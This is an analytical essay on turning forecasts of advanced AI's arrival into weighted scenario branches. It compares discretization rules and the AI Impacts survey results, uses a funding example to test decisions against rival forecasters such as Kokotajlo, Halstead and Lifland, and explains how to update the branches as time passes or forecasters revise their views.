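The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) has four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD calls all four plausible, so each one deserves to be taken seriously, but readers can't infer from this whether acceleration is more likely than a stall. Weighting the scenarios equally would put 50 percent on progress stalling or slowing and 25 percent on acceleration, but their plausibility doesn't justify either figure. Pathak (2026), in *Growth trajectory of AI is highly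 uncertain through 2030*, reports that the experts involved had little confidence in their ability to predict AI progress. Their low confidence is a reason to give rough probabilities or wide ranges, but not to think the four scenarios are equally likely.

Counting gives even less guidance in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which sorts five scenarios into three trajectories for AI capabilities. At least one trajectory therefore has only one scenario. A reader who weights the scenarios equally gives that trajectory 20 percent, while one who weights the trajectories equally gives it 33 percent. Scenarios that share a trajectory differ in matters such as international cooperation, which may have nothing to do with how fast AI advances.

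*AI 2027* has only one arrival date, which stopped being Kokotajlo's median while the team was writing. According to the AI Futures Project, his median was 2027 when work on the first draft began in January 2024, and it was still 2027 a year later. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland says on AXRP that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to it.

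2027 was at first Kokotajlo's median arrival year and later his mode. Readers of the published scenario can infer that its authors thought arrival in 2027 was about as likely as in any other single year, but not that they thought it would probably happen by then.

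## Errors in the forecast and revising the branches over time

Kokotajlo moved his median by a year while his team was writing *AI 2027*. In the running example, the better three-point rules get the mean date wrong by less than a year. If forecasts can be wrong by much more than that, the choice of rule might not matter.

### Whether the rule matters when the forecast is doubtful

A set of branches has two sources of error. *Discretization error* comes from replacing the forecast curve with a few dates, and *input error* is the error in the curve itself. According to UT Austin, people often assume that input error is so much larger that any discretization method will do.

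Hammond and Bickel (2017), in *Discretization Precision and Assessment Error*, tested this assumption on beta distributions of many shapes. They treated each distribution as an expert's forecast and allowed for errors in its P10, P50 and P90. Many other distributions matched those percentiles within the allowed error, and any of them might have been the true one. They compared how much the mean and variance varied among these candidates with how much they differed between pairs of discretization methods.

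The choice of method usually affected the mean little compared with the input error, but it mattered for the variance and higher moments even when the input error was large. Hammond and Bickel therefore advise analysts to use the best method they can, even when the forecast is doubtful. They did not cover lognormal distributions, specific decisions, or how errors build up in a tree with several uncertainties, which they left for later work.

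AI forecasts look more like the lognormals. In the running example, the mean is proportional to the median, so moving the median from 10 years to 5 halves the mean, and moving it to 20 doubles the mean. The three common rules understate the mean by 1.5 to 11 percent. The next table shows, for each rule, the error in the median that would cause the same error in the mean.

| Rule | Error in mean | Equivalent error in median | Error in variance | Equivalent error in median |
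|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Pearson-Tukey | −1.5% | 2 months too early | −37% | 2.0 years too early |
| Swanson's rule | −5.1% | 6 months too early | −60% | 3.7 years too early |
| 25-50-25 rule | −10.8% | 13 months too early | −66% | 4.1 years too early |

Swanson's rule is accurate enough for the mean, since few forecasters would claim to know their median to within six months. An error of 3.7 years in a ten-year median is more serious, although many AI forecasts have probably been wrong by more than that.

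The forecaster may also misjudge the outer dates. Suppose the median is right, but January 2063, the supposed P90, could really be anything from P88 to P92, with a matching error at P10. The true mean could then be anywhere from 15.2 to 18.1 years, and the true variance from 298 to 751, compared with 467 in the original forecast. At the low end of the variance range, the input error is about the same as the loss from extended Pearson-Tukey. If the range is P85 to P95 instead, the mean could be anywhere from 13.5 to 21.5 years and the variance from 153 to 1,667, and the input error is much larger than the differences between rules.

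An error of five percentage points is not extreme for an AI forecast. Halstead corrected his own model's figure for January 2035 by nearly twice that. So although the method was found to affect the variance even with large input errors, this may not hold for forecasts this skewed.

The better rule is still worth using. Input errors can go either way, so some cancel when a planner averages several forecasts. But the three common rules lose variance on every lognormal, and averaging more forecasts doesn't correct that. Switching to a better rule also takes no extra work if the analyst already has the whole curve.

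For some payoffs, the median matters even though the mean and variance matter little. At 5 percent interest, the $1 million payment due on arrival costs $719,000 today if the median is 5 years, $562,000 if it is 10 and $382,000 if it is 20. All three fixed rules were within 1.5 percent of the true cost in the ten-year case.

### How much the question changes the answer

Surveys show how large input errors can be, because they sometimes include two versions of nearly the same question. The research group AI Impacts has been surveying AI researchers since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, the group published its newest results in September 2026, using answers the researchers gave in December 2024.

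In the survey, *high-level machine intelligence* means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' combined forecast gave this a 50 percent chance by 2042. In a separate question about when every occupation could be automated, the 50 percent date was 2098. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so it is hard to see why the second date is 56 years later. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey aren't sure either, though they think the different definitions and wording may explain part of the gap.

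The gap appears in more than one survey. The table also includes the two previous rounds, which are now mainly of historical interest. The later dates for occupations in those rounds come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey.

| Year of answers | Every task: 50% date | Wait | Every occupation: 50% date | Wait | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
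| 2022 | 2059 | 37 years | 2164 | 142 years | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 74 years | 4.1 |

Both waits halved in two years, and the ratio between them stayed close to four. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the questions were almost identical from round to round, so changes in wording can't explain much of the shift to earlier dates.

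How lopsided the forecast is also hardly depends on which question the researchers answered. In 2023 they gave a 10 percent chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and the same chance of machines automating every occupation by 2037. Combined with the medians, these dates imply an early sigma of about 1.4 for tasks and 1.5 for occupations. The wording therefore stretched the whole forecast by a factor of four. In the running example, the same stretch would move the median from 5 years to 20 and the mean wait from 8 years to 33, a far larger change than any choice of three-point rule makes.

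A survey can ask for the probability that advanced AI arrives by a given year, or for the year by which that probability reaches a given level. The first format can pull answers towards an equal split, as described in the previous section. A lognormal fitted to the distorted answers in that section's example (27, 50 and 65 percent) has the right median, but its sigma is about 1.9 and its mean wait is about 60 years instead of 16.5.

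Survey forecasts also depend on who responds. About 10 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded, and 1,580 remained after screening. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less in the journals and conferences the survey sampled from.

### Running the decision under rival forecasts

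Errors in the forecast are often a larger problem than errors from reducing it to branches, so a planner should work out the branches separately for two or three rival forecasts and see whether the best decision changes. The planner has to decide how much weight each forecast deserves only if it does.

This is different from giving each forecaster one branch. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives three forecasts of when the automated coder will arrive, all assuming that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. The waits in the table start from the publication date, 16 August 2026. The fitted curves have separate early and late sigmas, like the one for Ord's forecast.

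| Forecaster | P10 | P50 | P90 | Mean wait, Swanson's rule | Mean wait, fitted curve | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 1.7 years | 1.8 years | 71% |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 8.1 years | 12 years | 44% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 15 years | 25 years | 31% |

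If each forecaster had one branch, the branch dates would be the three medians, which range from November 2027 to January 2030. The late tails would disappear, even though about a third of the three forecasts' combined probability falls after January 2030. The branches would show how much the forecasters disagree, but not how unsure each one is.

This can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a two-year programme costs $60 million and is worth $100 million, but only if it finishes before the automated coder arrives. With one equally weighted branch per forecaster, only Kokotajlo's date falls within the two years, so the risk that the coder arrives first appears to be 33 percent and the programme looks worth funding. Averaging the three full forecasts gives a risk of 49 percent, at which the programme loses $9 million on average. Applying Swanson's rule to each forecaster separately gives an average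 risk of 43 percent, which leads to the right decision not to fund the programme.

The three results are also useful before they are averaged. The programme is clearly not worth funding on Kokotajlo's forecast, narrowly not worth funding on Halstead's, and worth funding on Lifland's, so a planner who trusts Lifland most can see that the decision depends on that trust.

The table also shows a limit to the 2017 result about the mean. On Lifland's forecast, Swanson's rule gives a mean wait about two fifths shorter than the fitted curve does. Which mean is closer to the truth depends on what happens after 2070, and Lifland's percentiles don't cover that period. Halstead's figures show how unreliable extrapolating beyond a forecaster's stated figures can be. The lognormal fitted earlier to his probabilities for 2030 and 2035 put his P10 in December 2026, only a month out, but put his P90 in early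 2043, almost seven years too early.

### When time passes without arrival

Even a perfect set of branches goes out of date. In the running example, the early branch of the extended Pearson-Tukey set puts AI's arrival 1.9 years away, in December 2028, with a weight of 18.5 percent. If AI hasn't arrived by January 2029, the obvious response is to delete that branch and scale up the weights of the other two, to 77 percent for January 2037 and 23 percent for October 2078.

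Deleting the earliest branch in January 2029 is a mistake, because that branch represented every arrival date up to early 2031. The deletion removes 18.5 percent of the forecast's probability, but two years of waiting have ruled out only 5.4 percent. The remaining branches then show no chance of arrival before 2037, while the original forecast, updated for the two years without arrival, implies a 47 percent chance. They also overstate the mean remaining wait, at 17.5 years instead of 15.3.

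The correct method is to go back to the curve, remove the part that has passed and scale up the rest. If s years have passed, the new chance of arrival by year t is

$$P(T \le t \mid T > s) = \frac{F(t) - F(s)}{1 - F(s)},$$

where F is the original cumulative distribution. To find the new P5, look up the date at which the original curve reaches 5.4 percent plus 5 percent of the remaining 94.6 percent, or 10.1 percent in total. That is 2.8 years after January 2027, or 0.8 years ahead. The new branches are in October 2029, September 2037 and March 2080, with the usual weights.

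| Years without arrival | Probability ruled out | New branches, in years from then | Mean remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.9, 10, 51.8 | 16.5 years |
| 2 | 5.4% | 0.8, 8.7, 51.2 | 15.3 years |
| 5 | 24.4% | 0.6, 8.6, 54.1 | 15.8 years |
| 10 | 50% | 0.6, 9.6, 61.0 | 17.7 years |

After ten years without arrival, the average remaining wait is longer than it was at the start. This is common in long-tailed forecasts, since each year that passes without arrival makes the slow possibilities more likely. But the early branch stays less than a year away. Readers may suspect a team of making excuses if it moves its early date every time that date passes, so the team should publish the original curve and explain the updating rule in advance.

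Scenarios based on brackets need less revision as time passes. With three equally likely brackets, each dated at its median, two years without arrival reduce the weight of the early bracket from 33 to 30 percent and move its date from October 2030 to March 2031. The other two dates stay the same and their weights rise to 35 percent each, so a team that had written a story for each bracket would hardly need to change them.

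The same calculation updates the weights on rival forecasters. The earlier example gave equal weight to two forecasters, one with a median of 3 years and the other with a median of 30. The early forecaster's weight should fall to 44 percent after two years without arrival and to 13 percent after five, because that forecaster gave an 85 percent chance of arrival within five years. Recomputing each forecaster's branches but leaving the weights at 50 percent would ignore most of what the planner has learned.

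A no-arrival branch gains weight in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 20 percent chance of no AGI by 2100. If AGI has not arrived by 2039 and nothing else has changed, the chance of no AGI by 2100 rises to 25 percent.

### When the forecaster changes their mind

Other things usually do change, and planners learn much more than whether AI has arrived. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median was November 2027.

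The AI Futures Project gave several reasons for the April change. One was that Kokotajlo now thought an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take people one year, instead of three, with an 80 percent success rate. He also thought that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. If the doubling time stays constant, lowering the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate.

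The next table shows how these revisions change Swanson's branches. The April announcement gives only medians, so the outer dates in the first two rows assume the same sigma as his August forecast, about 0.85, with waits counted from 2 April.

| Kokotajlo's forecast of the automated coder | Early branch (30%) | Middle branch (40%) | Late branch (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April revision | June 2027 | Late 2029 | Start of 2037 |
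| After the April revision | January 2027 | Mid-2028 | End of 2032 |
| August 2026, as published | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |

In April, the early branch moves about five months earlier, the middle branch well over a year and the late branch four years. When a forecaster shortens every wait by the same proportion, the later dates move the most. A scenario team would therefore need to rewrite its late scenario first, even though the news is about AI arriving sooner.

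The November update is harder to turn into branches. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4 percent.

In one method, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The procedure is the same as for removing years that have passed. An analyst deletes every run that conflicts with the evidence, sorts the remaining dates and reads off new percentiles. Their remaining runs had a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, only three months away, while their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When a model gives such a low probability to something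 that seems to have happened, the remaining runs come from its extremes, and the model itself may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues suspect that theirs may be, and they discuss several possible faults in it.

The curve fitted to Lifland's August percentiles for the automated coder gives about a 20 percent chance of arrival before 2028. By November he thought that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive by then, so his August median of January 2030 is too late for the middle branch. The headline forecasts in the November update don't cover his late branch, October 2070. If he now expects every wait to be shorter in the same proportion, a new median at the end of 2027 would bring that branch forward to about 2042. If the late tail represents a world in which AI progress stalls, it might stay near 2070. The analyst has to ask him which he means, because the two dates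 are 28 years apart.

Others doubt that the revision should be so large. Mowshowitz thinks that people who changed their forecasts sharply after METR's report should have made much of that change months earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that six weeks before the report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real work than forecasts like these imply, and that the gap is growing. He uses little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they looked at.

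With this much disagreement, it seems better to keep the August forecast as a rival to the November one for a while than to replace it. Mowshowitz gives a practical reason to keep both. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything important happens in 2027 and has no fallback. Testing a plan against both forecasts would reveal either fault.
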